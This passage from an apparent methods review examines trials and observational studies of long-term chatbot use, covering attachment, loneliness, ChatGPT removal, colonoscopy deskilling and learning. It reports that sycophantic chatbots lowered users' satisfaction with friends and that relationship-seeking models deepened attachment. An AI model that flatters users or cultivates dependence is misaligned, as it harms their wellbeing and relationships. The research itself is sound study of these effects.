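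The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race. Each person talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each setting had about 400 people. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

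Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100. On average, they found the relationship-seeking models 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones and 5.4 points more likeable, but no more helpful. Appeal peaked near +0.5 and was lower at +1. Attachment, seeing the AI as a friend, and wanting AI companionship in future followed the same pattern. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that gushes or claims a life story puts people off.

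Participants' belief that AI systems really are conscious rose steadily with the setting rather than peaking, so raising the setting from +0.5 to +1 would reduce attachment but strengthen that belief.

The location of the peak matters because commercial chatbots seem to be approaching it. The team used an automatic grader to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how relationship-seeking they were. The median model from 2025 scored the same as Llama at a setting of 0.28.

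### How two settings can miss a hump

Suppose the five settings produced these average scores for attachment (the numbers are invented):

| Setting | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 40 | 42 | 46 | 50 | 46 |

A trial that compared only the default model with the warmest one would find an attachment score of 46 in both groups, and researchers might conclude that warmth has no effect on attachment. A trial that compared warmth settings of −1 and +1 would find a six-point difference. Researchers might draw a straight line between the two scores and predict 44.5 at +0.5, where the true score is 50. They could not detect the mistake from either trial's data, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

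One of the real outcomes showed something like this. At the end of the month, participants could leave immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye. The share was highest for moderately relationship-seeking models, but it was also raised at the coldest setting. As a result, the average for the warm settings did not clearly differ from the average for the cold settings, even though the share varied from setting to setting.

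With a fixed number of participants, adding settings leaves fewer people at each. With 400 people per setting, a comparison of any two settings can reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 SD or more. Fitting one curve through all five settings is more precise because it uses everyone's data, but it requires assuming the curve's general shape. The most flexible curve that Kirk and colleagues used has four constants, which leaves only one spare setting for checking the fit.

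### What changed over the month

In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the warm models slightly less engaging over time and the cold ones slightly more so. A trial of a single conversation would have greatly overestimated the appeal of warmth, and developers who train their models on people's reactions to single conversations might make the same mistake.

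Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. This separation distress was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models, and it rose by about 2 points a week across all settings, slightly faster at the warmer ones. Over the same period, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues see an early resemblance to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less.

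However, most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. Some of it may have been a reaction to the ending, and that reaction would have looked the same in a two-week trial. The differences between conversation topics give better evidence of gradual build-up. People who discussed their emotional lives relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed policy did, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. The gap between the two groups in how comfortable they felt confiding in it more than doubled.

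None of this improved their mental health. The team combined standard questionnaires into scores for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and wellbeing) and social health (loneliness and social connection). People with relationship-seeking models did not differ in emotional health from those with relationship-avoiding ones, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD either way. Their social health was 0.04 SD better (margin of error 0.02 worse to 0.10 better). People felt a little happier immediately after talking to a warm model, but the benefit shrank over the month.

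People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people assigned to policy debates. To find out whether the first group had got worse or the second better, Kirk and colleagues compared both with a separate study of 1,506 people who had one session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. A month of emotional conversations left people no worse off than a single session, whereas a month of policy debates seemed to leave them better off. The gap may therefore reflect a benefit of debating policy that emotional conversations didn't provide.

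That comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. The studies also measured interest in AI companionship at different times. Repeated use of a warm chatbot raised this interest by about 6 points, and a single session had no clear effect, but researchers asked the first group straight after their last conversation and the second group a month after their only one. The effect could therefore depend on how recent the exposure was instead of how much had accumulated. Asking the first group again a month after the trial could have separated these explanations. The goodbye task avoids the problem because both groups did it right after a conversation, and the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of use as after one session.

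### Heavy use inside a trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the assigned exposure was a kind of conversation. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to one of three ways of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). After four weeks, they found no significant effects of either on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use of AI. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

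The trial randomised only the way people talked and the type of conversation. Participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might well have talked longer. The second result, which compares heavy and light users, therefore comes from a cohort study inside the trial. It has the same risks of confounding and reverse causation as any cohort study, and does not prove that heavy use is harmful.

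*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports that the associations with heavy use were small in the first version of the paper. Everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised less, but without a group that didn't use ChatGPT, nobody can tell whether it contributed to either change.

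Adjusting for time spent talking causes another problem. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper led by OpenAI, reported that voice was associated with better wellbeing than text after adjustment for duration of use. But people chose how long to talk after they knew which version they had. If a pleasant voice encouraged unhappy people to talk longer, then among people who all talked for ten minutes, the voice and text users would no longer be alike. Comparing the groups without adjusting for duration preserves the randomisation, and Fang and colleagues' revised paper reported no significant effect of voice.

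To test whether time itself does harm, researchers would have to randomise it. They could assign people to 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day. Or they could let people choose but offer a random half a small reward for talking longer, and then calculate:

effect per minute = difference in loneliness ÷ difference in daily minutes

If the half offered the reward talks ten more minutes a day and ends up 0.05 SD lonelier than the other half, each extra daily minute adds about 0.005 SD. The estimate compares everyone offered the reward with everyone not offered it, so it does not matter if some people ignore the offer. It assumes that the reward affects loneliness only by changing how long people talk, and that the 0.05 SD difference is not due to chance.

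### Heavy users of ChatGPT outside the trial

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users, whose behaviour shows how unrepresentative a few assigned minutes of use can be. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on at least one day. Automatic graders searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, dependence and the like, without any person reading them. The team also followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months and received 4,076 responses to a short survey.

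Most conversations were neutral or practical. A small number of people had a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, and the heaviest tenth of users showed more signs of emotional dependence and felt they socialised less. An average across all users hides this concentration. A trial that recruits the general public and assigns five minutes a day will include few of these people and give them far less than their usual dose.

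The platform data cannot show how heavy use affected people, because the study didn't measure how lonely they were before they began using ChatGPT. The survey is weaker still. It reached people through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, which anyone could close, while voice mode was at first available only on phones. Power users were only slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, which may mean that the most attached users didn't answer.

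### Word games, a neutral chatbot and a stranger

The result of a trial also depends on what the comparison group does. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Word games also take time and attention, so any difference between the groups should come from the social side of chatting. Participants sent screenshots as proof that they had done their task, which they did on an average of 6.6 days a week.

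Among the 155 participants who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how much they thought the task had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika group felt a stronger need for someone to talk to, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the stronger need as a greater desire to connect with other people. Participants were asked whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so a high score could mean a healthy desire for friends or an unmet need.

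People who saw Replika as more humanlike were also more likely to believe that it had helped their relationships, but their scores on the social health questionnaire were no better. A survey that only asked users whether a chatbot had helped them would have recorded a benefit that the questionnaire did not detect. Four weeks after the trial, only 22% of the Replika group said they had continued using it at all, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This doesn't suggest that three weeks of using Replika is enough to make most people dependent on it.

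In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one isolated the effect of flattery. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

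By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but by a smaller margin. Their time with other people had not changed, and neither had their intellectual humility or how well they felt other people understood them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people began comparing their friends with a chatbot that seemed to understand them effortlessly. Lower satisfaction was associated with a narrower gap between feeling understood by people and by the AI, although the trial did not randomise that gap.

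This is the best trial evidence so far that a common fault in chatbots can affect life outside the chat within weeks. But several other results showed no effect, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome. The group without AI didn't fill in the weekly surveys that asked about satisfaction, so it is hard to say whether flattery made people less satisfied or the neutral chatbot made them more satisfied.

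The dose was also unusually concentrated. Based on Anthropic's figures, about one Claude conversation in 185 contains sycophantic guidance, so a person with 1,000 conversations a year would have about five that do. Participants had 12 in three weeks, more than two years' worth at that rate. Someone who mainly asks about relationships, where the rate is 25%, would reach 12 after 48 conversations on that topic. The trial may therefore approximate the exposure of people who often seek relationship advice, but not that of the average user.

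A third comparison is with another person. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial there with 296 students in their first semester. Every day for two weeks, they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Li's thesis on the trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), notes that the team had registered its plans in advance.

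Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, was no better for loneliness than journaling, though students were in a less negative mood after it. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students were more likely to show concern in return when texting a person, and Li thinks the chance to give support may be what was missing with the chatbot.

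This null result is more informative than most because loneliness did fall among the students who texted a stranger. That shows the trial could detect an improvement, so any benefit from Sam was probably smaller. If none of the three groups had changed, two weeks might have been too short, or the questionnaire too insensitive. The result does not show that Sam did harm. The researchers also say that AI companions could still help more isolated people. A fellow student can become a friend on campus, but an elderly person who rarely leaves home may not have that alternative.

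### What a few weeks can rule out

The table compares the five trials. The last column shows the smallest difference each trial had an 80% chance of detecting, calculated with the sample-size formula from the section on cohorts. The formula leaves out adjustment for people's starting scores, which usually improves precision.

| Trial | Comparison | Assigned dose | Main result | Detectable difference |
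|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot | 20 conversations of 5–10 minutes in 4 weeks | More attachment, no effect on emotional or social health | 0.14 SD |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and type of conversation | At least 5 minutes a day for 4 weeks | No significant effects | 0.22 SD |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | At least 10 minutes a day for 3 weeks | No effect on loneliness or social health | 0.45 SD |
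| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | Lower satisfaction with social life, same time with others | 0.21 SD |
| Li | Chatbot, stranger or journal | Daily for 2 weeks | Less loneliness only with a stranger | 0.40 SD |

When the researchers required a set number of minutes of use, the total was less than four hours. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day exceeds that on the fourth day.

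The studies listed in the table with "no significant effect" also differ greatly in how large an effect they could have missed. Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed a harm or benefit of 0.3 SD, which would be large for a population. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores and had a margin of error of only 0.05 SD for emotional health. Their result rules out a 0.1 SD change, for better or worse, in the average person's emotional health within a month from using a warm chatbot rather than a cold one. But both groups used AI, so the result does not rule out an effect of AI use itself, such as the increase in loneliness that Fréget, Reshef and Senik found.

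A precise null result over four weeks does not rule out substantial slow harm. Suppose warmth lowers emotional health by 0.04 SD every four weeks and nobody recovers. A trial as precise as Kirk and colleagues' would miss this effect about two times in three. After a year, the loss would be 0.52 SD, enough to raise the share of people past a cutoff from 5% to 13%. If the harm instead levelled off after the first four weeks, the share would rise only to 5.4%. The same trial result is compatible with either pattern, and equally with a slow benefit of the same size.

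The trials provide even less evidence about harm that takes time to appear. If people who find their friends less satisfying eventually see them less often, Ibrahim and colleagues would have detected the dissatisfaction but not the loss of contact.

An average can also hide people who react strongly. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattery had larger effects on people with weaker social networks or more agreeable personalities. Guingrich and Graziano found that their more vulnerable participants reported no greater effects on their relationships, but there were only 31 of them. We can learn little from either result about people in a mental health crisis, who are unlikely to join a paid study and complete a task every day.

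Longer trials would help, and they need not cost much more if most of the measurement is automatic. Researchers could randomly assign people to use the same chatbot for 4, 12 or 26 weeks and test everyone at the same interval after their last conversation. If the effect grew with the number of weeks, that would show that it accumulates with exposure. An ethics committee might reasonably object if researchers gave people a chatbot they suspect is harmful for six months, but it would have less reason to object if the trial gave habitual users a less flattering chatbot than their usual one.

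## Studies of what happens when AI is taken away

A trial that introduces people to AI can study only the beginning of their use. If someone has used ChatGPT every day for three years, four more weeks add little, and researchers can't undo her past use, but they can ask her to stop. Any effects of those years are already present when the study begins, so researchers don't have to wait for them to build up.

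Taking AI away can reveal benefits as well as harms. If ChatGPT had been reducing its users' loneliness, they should become lonelier without it. The design also works when almost everyone has already used AI. Outages also remove AI, but usually only for hours.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people in the United States who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for a month or more. In mid-2026 they randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. About 84% of participants used AI most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially.

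Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. (The p-value implies a margin of error from about 0.01 to 0.19.) The 14-day group also saw more people in person (by 0.18 SD) and felt better supported (by 0.10 SD). The gap in time spent socialising widened as the days passed. Emotional state, general wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly.

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered another survey. The 14-day group was 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group, but the margin of error (about 0.03 to 0.30) is too wide to show that the effect had grown. The 14-day group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which had not been the case at the end of the break.

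Zhao and colleagues think AI displaces small exchanges with other people. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may call her mother, and they may go on to talk about other things. Some participants described this, but only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned asking a person for help instead of AI. About 42% reported better social interactions, another 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed ones. An exploratory analysis linked part of the fall in loneliness to spending more time with other people and being more satisfied with them after one week. The researchers did not randomise either of these factors, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

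It is also unclear why the effect outlasted the break. The 14-day group said they were still using AI much less than the one-day group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was small and could easily have been due to chance. Perhaps the 14-day group had got back into the habit of asking other people questions. Or perhaps, after two weeks without AI, they gave the answers they thought fit someone who could manage without it.

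### Expectations, payment and dropout

Participants could not be blinded, because they knew they had lost ChatGPT and for how long. They also reported their own loneliness and social contact, and someone who expects a break from technology to bring her closer to people may notice more of her conversations. If participants had only been trying to give pleasing answers, their scores for emotional state should have improved too, but those scores did not improve. Expectation could therefore explain the result only if it was specifically about social life, which is possible because people often say that technology isolates us.

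The payments also differed: people who complied with the 14-day break received $80, and the one-day group received $5.71. The extra money probably had little direct effect on loneliness, but it could have paid for a dinner with friends. Everyone in the trial had also agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week. People who need AI for their jobs, or who can't go an evening without it, would have been less likely to agree, so the result may not apply to them.

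About 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey of the main trial, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the extra people who stayed in the 14-day group, roughly 13.5% of its finishers, would have dropped out of the one-day group, they would have to have ended up about 0.7 SD less lonely than the other finishers for dropout alone to produce a difference of 0.10 SD (0.10 ÷ 0.135). A gap that large seems unlikely, though dropout could account for part of the effect.

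Of the participants in the 14-day group who finished, 19% had used AI during the break, which would usually make the measured effect smaller than the effect of stopping completely. The true percentage may be higher, because the monitoring could not detect participants using a different chatbot on their phones.

### Years of use or minutes a day?

When people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had held an account for longer. Minutes of daily use made no detectable difference to the size of the fall. If the coefficient for account tenure (0.11) is per standard deviation (SD) of tenure, the predicted fall in loneliness is about 0.21 SD for someone with tenure one SD above average and almost zero for someone one SD below.

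The trial's results fit a dose measured in years of use better than one measured in total minutes. If total minutes mattered, as Haber's rule would suggest, doubling someone's daily use would have the same effect as doubling her years of use. But a person who has turned to ChatGPT first for three years may have stopped asking her colleagues things, whether she uses it for twenty minutes a day or ninety.

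But the researchers randomised the length of the break, not how long people had been using AI. They balanced the groups on tenure before assigning anyone, so it is fair to compare a 14-day break with a one-day break among long-standing users, or among newer users. Any difference in the effect between long-standing and newer users may not be due to tenure, however. Early adopters may be older or work alone more often, and any such trait could make a break from AI more sociable. The long-standing group also excludes people who started early and then quit.

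Measurement error could produce the same pattern. Participants reported both figures themselves, and they could probably remember roughly when they opened an account more easily than they could estimate their daily minutes. Random error in the minutes would hide a real link with loneliness. The trial also excluded the lightest users, those who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day.

Researchers can't randomize how long existing users have already used AI, but they could randomize when new users start. They might give free subscriptions to people who don't yet use AI, at randomly chosen dates over two years, then end all the subscriptions in the same fortnight. Until someone does this, cohort studies should at least include one question about when participants began using AI.

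### Colonoscopy before and after routine AI

Losing a professional skill would be a more serious chronic harm than loneliness, because loneliness can change within days while a skill takes years to build. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors perform colonoscopies, in which they examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had done more than 2,000. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and from then on the date of the appointment determined whether it was switched on.

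The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same.

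Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they spent searching for growths. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that their age and sex do not explain.

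Chance could also have contributed, because groups that score unusually high in one period tend to score closer to average in the next, whatever happens in between. The fall was steepest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates. The rate also fell more among the five women doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%.

The results of examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt. In a randomised trial, the same system had raised detection by about a fifth. If the doctors and patients had not changed, the rate with AI should have been around 34%, but it was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI before the system was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them have already got worse at working without it. That would not explain why detection with AI was also below the earlier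 unaided rate, unless the doctors had also become less attentive when using AI. A change in the patients would lower the rates both with and without AI.

Even a real drop might not mean that the doctors had lost ability overall. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, call this kind of change "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the system to spot growths may focus instead on exposing hidden folds of the bowel, which is harmless unless the system is off or wrong. In their reply to the letter, the Polish team describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

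Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the removal of AI in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of any kind, not only an adenoma, that was at least 5 millimetres in size.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
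|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group's results differed clearly from those before AI, after adjustment for differences between patients. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, but its own margin of error (0.53 to 0.89) overlaps with it.

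The studies don't flatly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be real but fade after AI is removed. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have lost no skill because they never relied on the system; their detection rate did not rise when they used it. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

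Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI arrived. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal", though three years of extra practice could again mask a loss. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of deskilling in medicine and found only the Polish study. One before-and-after comparison in 19 doctors is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it supports little beyond that.

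### Eighteen people who swapped conditions

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, reported that people who write essays with AI build up a "cognitive debt". They assigned 54 people, in three groups of 18, to write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Over three sessions, electrodes on the scalp measured connectivity, which is how closely the activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Connectivity was lowest in the ChatGPT group, who also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

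None of that shows a lasting effect, because people who hand over part of a task naturally do less while working on it. The claim of a debt depends on a fourth session with only 18 participants, in which some of the ChatGPT group wrote without help and some of the group without tools wrote with ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues report reduced connectivity in two frequency bands among those who had lost ChatGPT, and interpret it as under-engagement.

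If the 18 participants were split evenly, nine people swapped in each direction, enough to detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the full design needed about 159 participants. They also point out that people in the fourth session wrote on topics they had already written about, and that no group kept its old tool for comparison. Familiarity with the topic alone could therefore have changed the brain recordings. The original paper also reports the fourth session's quoting results in opposite directions in two places.

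Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity does not necessarily mean less thinking and could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. In the quoting task, people who had used a search engine did as well as people who had used no tools. If a debt grew with every task people handed over, the search engine group should have done somewhat worse.

A simpler problem with the comparison is that, by the fourth session, the group without tools had practised writing unaided three times and the ChatGPT group had not practised it at all. The groups could therefore differ even if ChatGPT had not impaired anyone.

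### Two randomised tests of learning

Larger experiments in 2026 measured what people can do after AI help ends, and their results conflict. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants worked through problems with or without GPT-5, which already had the answer to each one. Then the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

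| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved by controls | Skipped after AI | Skipped by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the original fractions experiment, the team excluded anyone who solved too few of the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, but those in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. When the team improved the design by excluding people based on their scores on an unaided test taken beforehand, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (0.20 SD), and the difference in skipping was no longer clear.

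In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the controls, and those who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, well above the controls. Ignoring the AI can't have improved anyone's fractions, so the people who ignored it must have differed from the average control to begin with. Those who asked for hints may have too, so these differences are only weak evidence that asking for answers causes the harm.

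Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others (0.28 SD) on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), and graders rated their new, unaided essays higher.

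The students mostly used the chatbot as a tutor. Only 9% of those who used it had it do the work for them, and these students wrote better essays in the first session but not a week later. This group was only about seven people, so the result is a hint at most. In Liu's fractions experiment, people had no reward for correct answers and could get the solution with one message, and most did. Contractor and Reyes based part of their participants' pay on performance, which gave the students a reason to learn.

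They also held study time roughly constant, but AI may harm learning most by reducing the time students spend studying. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI can solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of retention. This evidence is observational, but it covers years of ordinary homework, which laboratory sessions do not.

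Only Contractor and Reyes tested people again after a delay. Liu and colleagues tested participants within minutes, and say they don't know whether the impairment would last hours or days. Neither experiment began with people who had used AI for years to do something they once did well, so neither measures the loss of an established skill.

### Stopping is not starting in reverse

A removal study measures the effect of stopping AI use. If two weeks without ChatGPT make people 0.10 SD less lonely, we can conclude that ChatGPT had made them 0.10 SD lonelier only if stopping exactly undoes what starting did. Each of the hypothetical histories below would produce the same 0.10 SD fall in loneliness.

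| What years of use had done to loneliness | What happens during two weeks without AI |
|---|---|
| Raised it by 0.10 SD | All of the harm disappears |
| Raised it by 0.50 SD | A fifth of the harm disappears |
| Raised it by 0.30 SD | All of the harm disappears, but missing the chatbot adds 0.20 SD |
| Lowered it by 0.10 SD | The benefit disappears, but the break prompts extra visits to friends, which take off 0.20 SD |

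In the last row AI had been good for people, and a removal study would still make it look harmful.

Withdrawal, as in the third row, can take the form of grief, as it did for Replika's users, or of impatience. Ordinary effort may feel unusually slow after instant answers, which Liu and colleagues offer as one reason their participants gave up. If so, they were partly measuring the shock of losing the AI. Testing some people immediately after the AI is removed and others a week later would distinguish a passing reaction from a real loss of ability.

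The effect of stopping also depends on what people do instead. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, participants could phone a friend, use a search engine or put off a difficult letter until the two weeks were over. People can't put off letters indefinitely, so a permanent break might increase working hours even though the short one did not. The friends and colleagues participants turned to also still had AI. If a whole office lost it at once, everyone might be too busy to talk.

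Nobody knows how long recovery takes. A study that ends too early will miss harm that heals slowly, and it can't detect permanent harm, which some of the damage from lead seems to be. A study that tests people too late can miss harm that has already healed. The Norwegian doctors' final phase lasted months, so if they had lost some skill and regained it within a few weeks, the average would barely show it. Plotting their detection rate week by week after the AI was removed would show whether it began low and rose.

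Finally, a person who does poorly without AI may never have learned the skill, rather than lost it. The Polish doctors had learned to search a bowel unaided long before the AI arrived, but a trainee who starts with the system switched on may never learn to, as Levartovsky and Kopylov warn in another letter on the Polish study. Both may miss growths when the AI is taken away. The experienced doctor may need only a few weeks of working without it to recover the skill, while the trainee needs the training she missed.

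A single test after AI is taken away can't show whether a person lost a skill or never learned it. Researchers would need a score from before the person first used AI, and a comparison group that learned the same skill without it. Where no earlier score exists, they could give everyone the same practice and compare how fast they improve, because people generally relearn a skill faster than they learn it for the first time.

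## Where the comparison with pollutants and drugs fails

A microgram of lead is the same substance whether it comes from petrol or old paint, and it was the same in 1975 as in 1995. Lanphear and colleagues could therefore combine data on children from four countries in one dose-response curve. An hour with a chatbot, by contrast, varies with the model, the user and the people around her, and unlike lead, it may do her good. Each of these differences undermines a particular inference, but researchers have at least a partial remedy for most of the resulting problems.

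### A different model under the same name

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas, tested two OpenAI models in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from the same test in mid-August. GPT-4o behaved about as before. GPT-5's balance between helpful and harmful behaviour had completely reversed, although programmers still requested the model by the same name. A change in the testing probably doesn't explain the reversal, because it should have affected GPT-4o too.

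*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that a provider can update a model without changing its name. A log that lists only "GPT-5" may therefore cover two treatments with opposite effects.

The invented cohort below has a company replacing version A with version B at midyear.

| Period | Loneliness of non-users | Loneliness of users | Effect |
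|---|---|---|---|
| January to June (version A) | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| July to December (version B) | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| Whole year | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The average effect over the year really is zero, but neither version had an effect of zero. If *p* is the share of the year in which people used version A, then

average effect = −2*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 4*p*

If the company had waited until October to release version B, *p* would have been 0.75, and the researchers would have reported a benefit of one point. The next year, when everyone uses version B, the chatbot makes people two points lonelier.

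An average across versions can still be useful. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) gives the example of a patient who is considering surgery but cannot choose her surgeon. She needs to know how patients do on average, and researchers can estimate this without knowing who operated on whom. But they must adjust for anything that affects both whether people get the treatment and which version they get. If richer people are more likely to use a chatbot and also more likely to pay for version B, researchers must adjust for income, even if income has no other connection with loneliness. The analogy with surgeons is limited because next year's chatbot users may meet a model that did not exist during the study, whereas next year's patients will mostly have the same surgeons.

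*Compared to What?* (2026) lists three standard solutions: defining the treatment so narrowly that the remaining differences don't matter, testing several versions and showing that the effect is stable, or establishing when an average across versions is meaningful. In a cohort study, a narrow definition means recording the model version and date of every conversation. If nobody recorded the version, the method in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) gives a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate.

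Recording which version each person uses should be enough to study effects that appear within weeks. But researchers cannot observe the effects of using one version for ten years if no version stays in use that long. To study slow effects, they would have to measure something that all versions share, such as the rate of sycophantic replies, and treat each version as a different dose of it. Air pollution researchers similarly measure fine particles by mass, even though the particles' chemistry varies from city to city. This approach works only if the property being measured is the one that causes the harm.

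### The same hour, a different treatment

Unlike a particle of soot, a chatbot responds to the mood of the person using it, so Parikh and colleagues describe daily use of the same chatbot as a different, tailored intervention for every person.

The treatment can also change over time within one version. *When Chatbots Accommodate* reports that in four weeks of repeated conversations, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the weeks passed. It more often set limits on the conversation, referred users elsewhere or disagreed with them, though disagreement made up only 8% of that increase. The decline in questions remained when the researchers held the mix of users' emotional states at its first-week level, so it does not seem to reflect a change in how people felt.

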